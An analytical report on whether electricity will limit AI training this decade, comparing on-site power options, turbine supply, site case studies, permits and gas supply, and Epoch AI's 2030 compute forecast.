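A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a generator. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to generate electricity on the ground. They typically produce 30–60 MW each and can go from cold to full power in 5 to 10 minutes. Industrial turbines, designed for use on the ground, produce 5–50 MW and take about 20 minutes to reach full power. Crews can install an aeroderivative turbine in two to four weeks, but buyers of either type wait one to three years for delivery. xAI avoided much of this wait at its Colossus sites by renting turbines that fit on trucks.

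Utilities usually prefer much larger combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust to boil water and drive a second turbine with the steam. According to Pandey and colleagues, these plants are 50–80% more efficient than a single gas turbine. But the core of a large turbine weighs 300–500 tonnes, and a plant takes 24 to 30 months to build and test.

Gas engines work like car engines and produce 3–20 MW each. They run well at partial load and tolerate heat and dust better than many turbines. They also contain fewer parts made of rare alloys, so manufacturers can produce them faster. However, a large site needs many engines, and each needs regular servicing. Plans for a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, call for more than 670 engines to generate 2.58 GW.

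Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that air permits restrict, so permits are easier to get. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, sells them in units of 325 kilowatts. The largest plants in operation at the end of 2025 produced tens of megawatts, while 2.45 gigawatts are planned for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico. That would take about 7,500 units, and their cells need replacing every five or six years.

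### Solar power and nuclear reactors

Solar panels need no fuel, but a data centre also needs power at night. In a sunny place, a panel produces about a quarter of its rated power on average. One kilowatt of constant supply therefore requires about 4 kilowatts of panels, plus roughly 16 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the hours without enough sun. At assumed prices of $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the panels and batteries cost $8,000. A 1 GW site would need about 100 square kilometres of panels.

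The Emirati company Masdar announced a project with similar proportions in January 2025. It combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027, at a cost of about $6 billion. In cloudier places, gas generators could cover the weeks with the least sun. Latitude Media reports that Scale Microgrids has modelled such systems for data centres and found prices competitive with gas alone.

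Restarting a closed nuclear reactor is much quicker than building a new one. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* describes projects with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW. One is the Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019. In 2024, its owner, Constellation, agreed to sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. Restarting the 835 MW reactor should cost about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt.

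Crane also shows that a power plant can have trouble getting back onto the grid. In June 2026, US regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from another of its plants (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The nuclear regulator had also published a draft finding that the restart would cause no significant environmental harm. The reactor, which Constellation plans to restart in 2027, will supply the regional grid, so the deal adds to total generation without giving any particular data centre a faster connection.

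New reactors will probably come too late to help this decade. The two most recent large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten years to build and cost around $35 billion for 2.2 GW of capacity. Several companies are developing smaller reactors, and Google agreed in 2024 to buy up to 500 MW of power from them by 2035. Pandey and colleagues expect on-site nuclear power to add little new generation before about 2029.

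| Option | Build time | Cost per kW | Largest example | Fuel and site | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 1–3 years for delivery, then weeks | $1,500–2,000 | About 1.5 GW for the two Colossus sites | Gas pipeline, air permit | Factory slots, turbine blades |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | Up to 7 years for delivery, then 2–2.5 years | Roughly $2,000–3,000 | Nearly 8 GW ordered for one Ohio site | Gas pipeline, cooling water, air permit | Large turbines |
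| Gas engines | 15–24 months for delivery, then up to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 | 34 truck-mounted units at Colossus 1; 2.58 GW planned in Texas | Gas pipeline, air permit | Factory slots, maintenance |
| Fuel cells | About 3 months | $3,000–4,000 | Tens of MW; 2.45 GW planned in New Mexico | Gas pipeline | Price, one main supplier |
| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | $6,000–8,000 | 1 GW in the UAE, due in 2027 | About 100 km² per GW | Land, cloudy periods |
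| Restarted reactor | About 3 years | About $1,900 | Crane, 835 MW, due in 2027 | Uranium, an intact closed plant | Few suitable reactors |
| New large reactor | About 10 years | About $16,000 | Vogtle, 2.2 GW | Uranium, cooling water, nuclear licence | Construction, licensing |

The solar costs are per kilowatt of constant supply. The other costs are per kilowatt of installed capacity, so a site that needs spare generators will cost more.

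### Why turbines are scarce

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. Their order books have grown much faster than their factories.

| Manufacturer | Orders and reservations, 2026 | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova (US) | 122 GW | 30 GW a year by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy (Germany) | 69 GW | From about 20 to over 30 GW a year by 2028–30 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | 35 GW | 30% more output |

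GE Vernova (2026) reported a total of 122 GW at the end of September, almost double the 62 GW it had reported a year earlier. Jaffe (2026) gives the figures for the other two manufacturers and also reports that GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 GW in one quarter and shipped 3 GW. At 30 GW a year, GE Vernova would need about four years to deliver the 122 GW.

The waiting list for gas turbines is still growing. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that the company expected to sign 15 to 20 GW of contracts in the last quarter of 2026, and to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027. That would effectively fill its factories through 2032. Prices for new contracts are 10–20% higher than at the end of 2025. However, up to 60 GW of the 150 GW would be mainly reservations for later delivery, which some buyers might give up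 if demand for AI fell.

Past losses have made turbine manufacturers cautious about expanding. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, during a boom in US power plant construction, but less than 10 GW a year between 2017 and 2022. In late 2025, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy both planned to increase production without enlarging their factory sites.

Turbine manufacturers would need more blades to expand production faster. Each blade has to withstand extreme heat and speed, so manufacturers grow it as a single crystal of nickel alloy. Four companies make most Western blades, and they also supply jet engine makers. Some blades take 60 to 90 weeks to produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. SpaceX has started making its own blades.

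Suppliers of smaller equipment have more ambitious plans. Caterpillar intends to double its engine production and make 2.5 times as many turbines in 2030 as in 2024. Bloom Energy aimed to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, but Project Jupiter alone would need more than a year of output at that rate. New suppliers are a bigger risk. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator. Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* reports that Crusoe withdrew from the deal in September 2026. Crusoe had already ordered 13 converted jet engines from another company.

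### How much spare capacity a site needs

The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, so a typical customer loses it for around six hours a year. A site with no grid connection has to achieve similar reliability with a single power plant. The plant needs enough generators to carry the full load, a spare in case one fails, and usually a second spare so that engineers can shut one down for maintenance.

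Pandey and colleagues calculate how spare turbines affect the cost of power capacity for a data centre that needs 200 MW. Seven 30 MW turbines can carry the load, but the site would install nine to have two spares, giving a total capacity of 270 MW. At $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt installed, each kilowatt the site uses costs $2,300–2,700.

To estimate how much each spare turbine adds to reliability, suppose that every turbine is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. The site is short of power whenever fewer than seven turbines can run.

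| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Capacity above 200 MW | Hours a year short of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210 MW | 5% | 2,640 |
| 8 | 240 MW | 20% | 500 |
| 9 | 270 MW | 35% | 73 |
| 10 | 300 MW | 50% | 9 |
| 11 | 330 MW | 65% | 1 |

Under these assumptions, the site would need 10 or 11 turbines to match the grid. Operators can do better than the table suggests by scheduling maintenance for when the other turbines are working. But turbines produce less power in hot weather, so Pandey and colleagues also suggest 10 or 11 for sites in the American Southwest.

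Larger turbines need more spare capacity. If the same site used 100 MW machines, two would carry the load, and two spares would double the total to 400 MW. This is one reason developers often choose small machines even though they use more fuel. Mixing types of machine can also help. A plant built for Meta in Ohio has 306 MW of capacity for a 200 MW load, with 15 turbines for steady supply and 15 fast-starting engines to cover a failure.

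Comparing a data centre's generating capacity with its IT power can overstate how much of that capacity is spare. Plans for the Shackelford County site included 2.3 GW of engines, 64% more than its 1.4 GW of IT power. Most of the difference was for cooling on the hottest days, and the spare engines added only 10–17%.

Developers can also accept more power interruptions. Chip failures already interrupt training runs often, so a training site needs less backup power than one that serves users. Batteries help with short gaps in supply. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, SpaceXAI plans to install 3.3 GWh of batteries at Colossus 2, which would last about two hours at the facility's planned capacity of 1.7 GW.

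### How the first gigawatt sites got their power

xAI, now part of SpaceX, powered Colossus 2 mainly with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border from the data centre in Memphis. Satellite images from May 2026 showed about 1.5 GW of turbines serving Colossus 1 and 2. They included many temporary machines, which the company has to remove by July 2027. A permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW is due to replace them.

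At the end of November 2026, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Elon Musk said the link would provide almost another gigawatt (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*), though the utility did not confirm the figure. Company documents still describe the gas plant as the site's main source of power, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网*.

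Public claims about the capacity of Colossus 2 have been premature. In January 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported that the site had passed 1 GW. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power that month, rising to 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June.

Stargate Abilene, which Crusoe is building for OpenAI, combines grid power with ten gas turbines that can produce 360 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site's operating capacity at 0.3 GW in April 2026, including cooling. The later figures, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), cover IT power only. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered 618 MW, three-quarters of the planned total. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started operating around November 1.

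Abilene got its own power plant but was still not the fastest site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time in its first winter, and that later buildings fell behind schedule. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical data centre without its own power plant.

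Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing or building work to the point when a site can draw 1 GW, including cooling. The times below come from its site records and Cleanview's dates for New Carlisle.

| Site | Main power source | Construction began | First large section running | Reached 1 GW | Time to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Own gas turbines | February 2025 | October 2025 | By June 2026 | About 15 months |
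| New Carlisle | Grid | Mid- to late 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | About 18–22 months |
| Stargate Abilene | Grid and own gas turbines | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | About 29 months |

Colossus 2 had a head start because it used an existing building. The date for Abilene is uncertain because Epoch AI estimated it from how long earlier buildings took to finish.

New Carlisle used grid power and reached a gigawatt before either of the others. But large sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 generally secured their electricity in 2022 or 2023, before the rush of applications. A developer who applied for grid power today would probably wait much longer, so New Carlisle's speed is weak evidence that new sites should rely on the grid.

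Anthropic, which uses New Carlisle, now appears to be buying generators. Reuters' *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* describes an agreement for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, which works out at $2,000 per kilowatt. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company had commented. Some outlets call the machines turbines, but Reuters refers only to heavy-duty generators. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic avoided the back of the queue by taking over orders that a Texas supplier had placed with Caterpillar about two years earlier. The deal covers equipment and installation, so it does not yet add operating capacity.

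### Pollution permits

Gas turbines and engines emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, so they normally need an air permit before they can run. Texas granted the permit for the 360 MW plant at Abilene six days after Crusoe applied, but other on-site plants in the state have waited a year or more.

xAI started quickly partly by treating its turbines as temporary. It argued that machines staying less than a year did not need permits, and ran up to 35 of them at Colossus 1 on that basis. Punto Informatico's *Colossus 1 e 2* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency closed this loophole in January 2026 by requiring permits for temporary turbines too.

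The dispute has continued in Mississippi, where the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses the company of illegally installing and running 57 turbines in Southaven, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. The company failed to get the lawsuit dismissed, and a court rejected the US Department of Justice's attempt to block it. In November, state regulators upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines. The case has not stopped Colossus 2 from growing so far, but a ruling against the company could restrict its use of its remaining temporary turbines.

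Permitting has more clearly caused delays elsewhere. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing, most of which depends on a 400 MW gas plant. Its development partner has repeatedly failed to get an air permit. If regulators classify the plant as a major source of pollution, approval would take years.

### Gas supply

A site also needs a pipeline that can carry enough gas. Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consultancy, calculate that efficient combined-cycle plants would burn 2.5 trillion cubic feet of gas a year to supply 450 TWh. At that rate, supplying a constant 1 GW would take about 133 million cubic feet (3.8 million cubic metres) a day. Small turbines use 50–80% more fuel for the same electricity, so they would need 200 to 240 million cubic feet a day.

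The US as a whole has plenty of gas. Generating the 450 TWh, an average of 51 GW, would take gas equal to about 8% of US consumption in 2023. Delivering gas to a particular site is harder. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to supply Project Jupiter. Thomas thinks full operation will probably slip from 2027 to 2028.

Higher gas prices would be a smaller problem for these plants than having no pipeline. Fuel cells burn 6,000–7,000 British thermal units (BTU) of gas per kilowatt-hour, so at an assumed price of $4 per million BTU, fuel costs $24–28 per megawatt-hour. Some analysts expect prices in certain markets to more than triple by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines*. Tripling the price would add $420–490 million a year to a 1 GW site's costs, about 4% of its expected revenue.

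The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz tested how exposed AI companies are to energy shocks. Ships normally carry about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas through the strait. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the growth in computing. US sites are partly protected because they burn domestic gas. Data centres in countries that import liquefied gas would face larger price rises.

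### Data centres in orbit

Data centres on satellites could run without the grid, gas supplies or local permits. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and a satellite that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time. Google's Project Suncatcher, a design study published in November 2025, estimates that a solar panel there could produce up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground. One of Nvidia's 227-kilowatt Vera Rubin racks would need about 760 square metres of panels with 22% efficiency.

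With no air or water around it, a satellite can release its heat only as infrared radiation. The power a radiator gives off is

power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴,

with power in watts, area in square metres and temperature in kelvin. Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates and is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 45°C, a flat panel radiating from both sides gives off about 1,050 watts per square metre, so the same rack would need about 220 square metres. A 1 GW data centre would need nearly a square kilometre, and somewhat more once the radiators also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. A hotter radiator could be smaller, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

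Signal delay would be a small problem within a group of satellites. Google's design places 81 of them within a kilometre of a central point, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. A laser signal would take 0.3 to 0.7 microseconds between neighbours and at most 6.7 microseconds across the group, which is less than it would take in fibre over the same distance. Bandwidth is a bigger problem. In a laboratory test, Google sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over one optical link, about a ninth of what NVLink provides to a single chip.

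The cost of a data centre in orbit depends mainly on launch prices. Suppose a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for every kilowatt it supplies. At about $1,500 per kilogram, the list price for a fully loaded Falcon Heavy, launching it would cost $30,000 per kilowatt. Google thinks the price could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the launch cost to $4,000 per kilowatt. Over a five-year life, that is $800 a year per kilowatt, close to the $880 that on-site power costs at $100 per megawatt-hour. The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite itself and the difficulty of replacing broken chips.

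Flight tests have been much smaller. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100, which ran a small language model in orbit. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Supplying 1 GW would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Together they would weigh 20,000 tonnes and need 200 flights of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes.

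## Which limit binds first

Electricity will probably be the first limit on the largest training runs this decade, followed closely by the supply of chips. Signal delay should matter only for runs more than ten times as large as electricity would allow. Analysts disagree about how much electricity will limit training, because AI developers can easily afford it but can't always get it when they want it.

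### Epoch AI's comparison for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each limit would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Assumed supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Bandwidth between sites | 4–20 petabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
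| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays on 2024 hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run has to stay within all of these limits, so the lowest one sets its maximum size. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, and that power would bind first, followed by chips. On a logarithmic scale, this figure is in the middle of the range for linked sites. It is also roughly what training compute would reach by 2030 if it kept growing fourfold a year from Llama 3.1 405B.

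The estimate for linked sites starts with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to 90 GW by 2030. Other computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would have 8 GW. Because growth rates and current capacity are uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW. A single 5 GW campus could also complete the run, but it would take more than 300 days.

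Taken at face value, these ranges make 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP less likely than the conclusion suggests. If each range covers 80% of the possibilities and the limits are independent, the chance that a limit allows a run this large is about 50% for power and 80% each for chips and data, so the chance that all three allow it is about a third. The real chance is probably higher, because Epoch AI used cautious estimates of supply. It also left out new power plants that a developer might pay for, which it thought could add much more power within three to five years.

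### How the forecast has held up

| | Forecast for 2030 | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4), or 1.3 × 10²⁷ (Nesov's inference) |
| Largest campus | 1–5 GW | 1.5–1.9 GW |
| US power capacity for AI | 30 GW | About 34 GW |
| Chips one developer could use for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | About 3 million at the end of 2025 |

Training compute is roughly on trend if Nesov's figure is right. Fourfold growth a year from Llama 3.1 405B gives about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for late 2026. Most leading models use much less, around 10²⁶ FLOP by Ostrovsky's estimate. From Nesov's figure, the largest run would have to grow about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

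Power for AI has grown much faster than the forecast assumed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. If the country has the same share of the world's roughly 46 GW of AI data centre capacity, it has already passed the 30 GW expected for 2030. Both the share and the total are rough, but even half of the total would be 23 GW, four years before the forecast date.

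The same trend could take US AI data centres to 100 GW by the end of the decade, according to Ostrovsky. A company with the share that Epoch AI assumed could then use 26 GW for one training run. At the efficiency in the 2024 projection, that would be enough for about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same amount that Epoch AI's central estimate of chip supply would allow.

Single sites have also progressed quickly. In a nine-month run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is already within the range for a single campus. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In the same kind of run, Hyperion could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of the 2030 figure.

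### Electricity as a share of cost

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. According to Ostrovsky, this is mainly because energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay to power them. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days.

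Current prices support the claim about cost. In Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario, buildings and chips cost $24 billion per gigawatt, or $4.8 billion a year over five years. Abilene is more expensive. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* says the 1.2 GW campus should cost well over $40 billion, which is at least $33 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt used all year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so electricity's share of the total is

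share = 8.76 million × price per MWh / (8.76 million × price per MWh + yearly cost of buildings and chips).

| Electricity price per MWh | Electricity cost per year | Share at $24 billion per GW | Share at $33 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 (grid) | $0.8 billion | 15% | 11% |
| $165 (most expensive on-site power) | $1.4 billion | 23% | 18% |
| $330 (twice that price) | $2.9 billion | 38% | 30% |

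Switching from grid power to the most expensive on-site power raises the total yearly cost by 8–11%, or about $600 million. A developer would lose about the same amount by leaving a $24 billion site idle for six or seven weeks. A developer who expects to wait longer than that for the grid would save money by paying for on-site power for a year.

Power plants have turned out cheaper relative to chips than Epoch AI expected. In 2024, it thought the infrastructure to power the chips would cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Gas generators at $2,000 per kilowatt cost $2 billion per gigawatt, about 13% of the $15 billion for the racks. Solar panels and batteries at $8,000 per kilowatt would cost 53% as much as the racks.

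### Equipment and permits

Utilities, grid operators and the International Energy Agency point to delays that higher prices do little to shorten. Transmission lines take years to build, large transformers and gas turbines take years to be delivered, and PJM's capacity price reached its legal maximum without attracting enough power plants.

Works in Progress calls the availability of electricity the main bottleneck, but attributes it to the difficulty of connecting so many new data centres and power plants to the grid, not to a shortage of energy. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes part of the delay to studies that assume every site draws full power at the same time. This assumption makes upgrades look larger and more expensive than they would need to be if data centres could reduce their demand at busy times.

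Regulatory limits may be easier to fix than a shortage of turbines, because regulators can change the rules without waiting for factories to build more equipment. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* makes this case, but it relies on Norris and colleagues' estimate of spare grid capacity, which does not account for local power lines.

Political opposition is harder to overcome with money. The Texas audit held up 17 data centres that had completed every other step, and they could not have paid for an exemption. Rising electricity bills could make such decisions more common. According to an independent monitor cited by Ostrovsky, data centres accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026.

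The two sides are partly answering different questions, and the cost argument is stronger for the largest run than for AI as a whole. The size of the largest run depends on what one developer can get, and a rich developer can outbid others for generators, as Anthropic reportedly did when it took over earlier orders. The 6 GW projected for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is only a fifth of the turbine capacity that GE Vernova plans to make each year by 2030. But outbidding only moves other buyers back in the queue, so the industry as a whole has to wait for factories to expand.

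Large numbers of finished chips waiting for power would be strong evidence that electricity is the tighter limit, as would falling chip prices while developers paid more for sites with a working power connection. If developers opened sites on time with their own generators while chip makers remained sold out, that would suggest chips are the tighter limit. The evidence so far is mixed. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt quickly using mainly its own turbines, but US developers have built very little of the on-site generation they have proposed.

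### Chips and money as rival limits

The limits on chip production in 2024 were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the manufacture of that memory. Epoch AI expected manufacturers to expand both enough for one developer to train on about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030.

Sales figures give a rough idea of how far AI computing is from its physical limits. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. That is enough power for about 17 million H100s, but the actual total in H100-equivalents is higher because newer chips do more computation per watt. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the leading US developer may have 15–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2026 and 2027. At that share, it would have had about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

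A developer starting with 3 million would need to double its capacity every year to reach 100 million by the end of 2030. World AI capacity seems to have grown about that fast in 2026, as its power rose by roughly half and chips became about 40% more efficient. Reaching 20 million, about the number needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would take growth of less than 50% a year. Chip production would therefore have to slow considerably to prevent a run of that size, although the developer could not use all of its chips for one run.

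Some forecasters expect limits on spending to slow the growth of compute after about 2028. The power of the largest site has recently grown 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from about 1.7 GW now to 9 GW in late 2028 and 48 GW in late 2030. At $24 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $216 billion in 2028 and $1.1 trillion in 2030. By comparison, the Carnegie Endowment estimates that planned spending on all the world's data centres is almost $1 trillion.

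A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need a much smaller 6 GW cluster, costing about $144 billion. Whether a company could afford one depends mostly on its revenue. Revenue at the fastest-growing AI developer has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Ostrovsky. If revenue kept growing faster than the cost of the largest cluster, money would not bind first. If revenue stalled, investors could stop paying for larger clusters well before power or chips ran out.

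### A one-year delay in power

If power arrives a year late, training compute doesn't necessarily fall a full year behind. In EPRI's example, fourfold yearly growth comes from 2.3 times as much power, chips that are 1.4 times as efficient and runs that last 1.26 times as long. Suppose a developer gets no additional power for a year, after which growth returns to fourfold. The lasting delay is

delay in years = ln(4 / growth during the delayed year) / ln 4.

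| What still improves during the year | Growth in compute | Compute compared with trend | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 25% | 12 months |
| Chip efficiency | 1.4-fold | 35% | 9 months |
| Chip efficiency and run length | 1.76-fold | 44% | 7 months |

If training compute grew fourfold a year from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030. The delay would move that date to between September 2030 and early 2031. The middle row is probably the most realistic for a delay late in the decade, because developers will soon have little reason to make runs longer. They would also have to replace older chips that still work to gain from better ones without using more power.

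The delay could also be temporary. If a developer kept receiving chips while it waited for power, it could connect two years' worth at once and return to the original trend.

### What a compute cap would mean for capability

Better algorithms have halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining roughly every eight months, according to research cited by S&P Global. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Analysts multiply this gain by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in "effective compute". With fourfold annual growth in actual compute, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year.

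Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times as much effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who does better than 84% of people. The estimate is based largely on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and has wide error bars.

| Growth in actual compute over a year | Growth in effective compute | Gain in standard deviations |
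|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 11-fold | 1.05 |
| 1.76-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 |
| None | 2.8-fold | 0.45 |

By this estimate, a year without additional power would slow progress to about two-thirds of its normal rate, and a year without any growth in compute would slow it to a bit under half.

The slowdown could be worse if compute stayed capped for several years. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A cap on compute would therefore also reduce the gains from better algorithms. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so a power shortage could slow the discovery of new methods.

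Recent data from OpenAI show how much the pace can change. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

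Better algorithms may explain only part of this. OpenAI also credits its investment in research and compute and, to a lesser extent, automation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and its unused compute all at once. If so, part of the acceleration was a delayed increase in compute, and the acceleration will not continue at the same rate once OpenAI has caught up.

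The size of the change is also uncertain. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Microsoft has since reported a score on the same test set similar to that of a recent OpenAI model, but one score cannot confirm the trend.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models useful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, and thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. Kaplan, who published a similar loss curve for Anthropic's models, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining compute could therefore leave room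 for large improvements.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of AI capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer answers. At Anthropic, however, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of that acceleration.

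The pace of software progress could matter more to capability forecasts than a one-year power delay. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76 and expects further major abilities to appear at 0.68–0.70. Log-perplexity would fall that far in about five or six months at the 2026 rate, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate.
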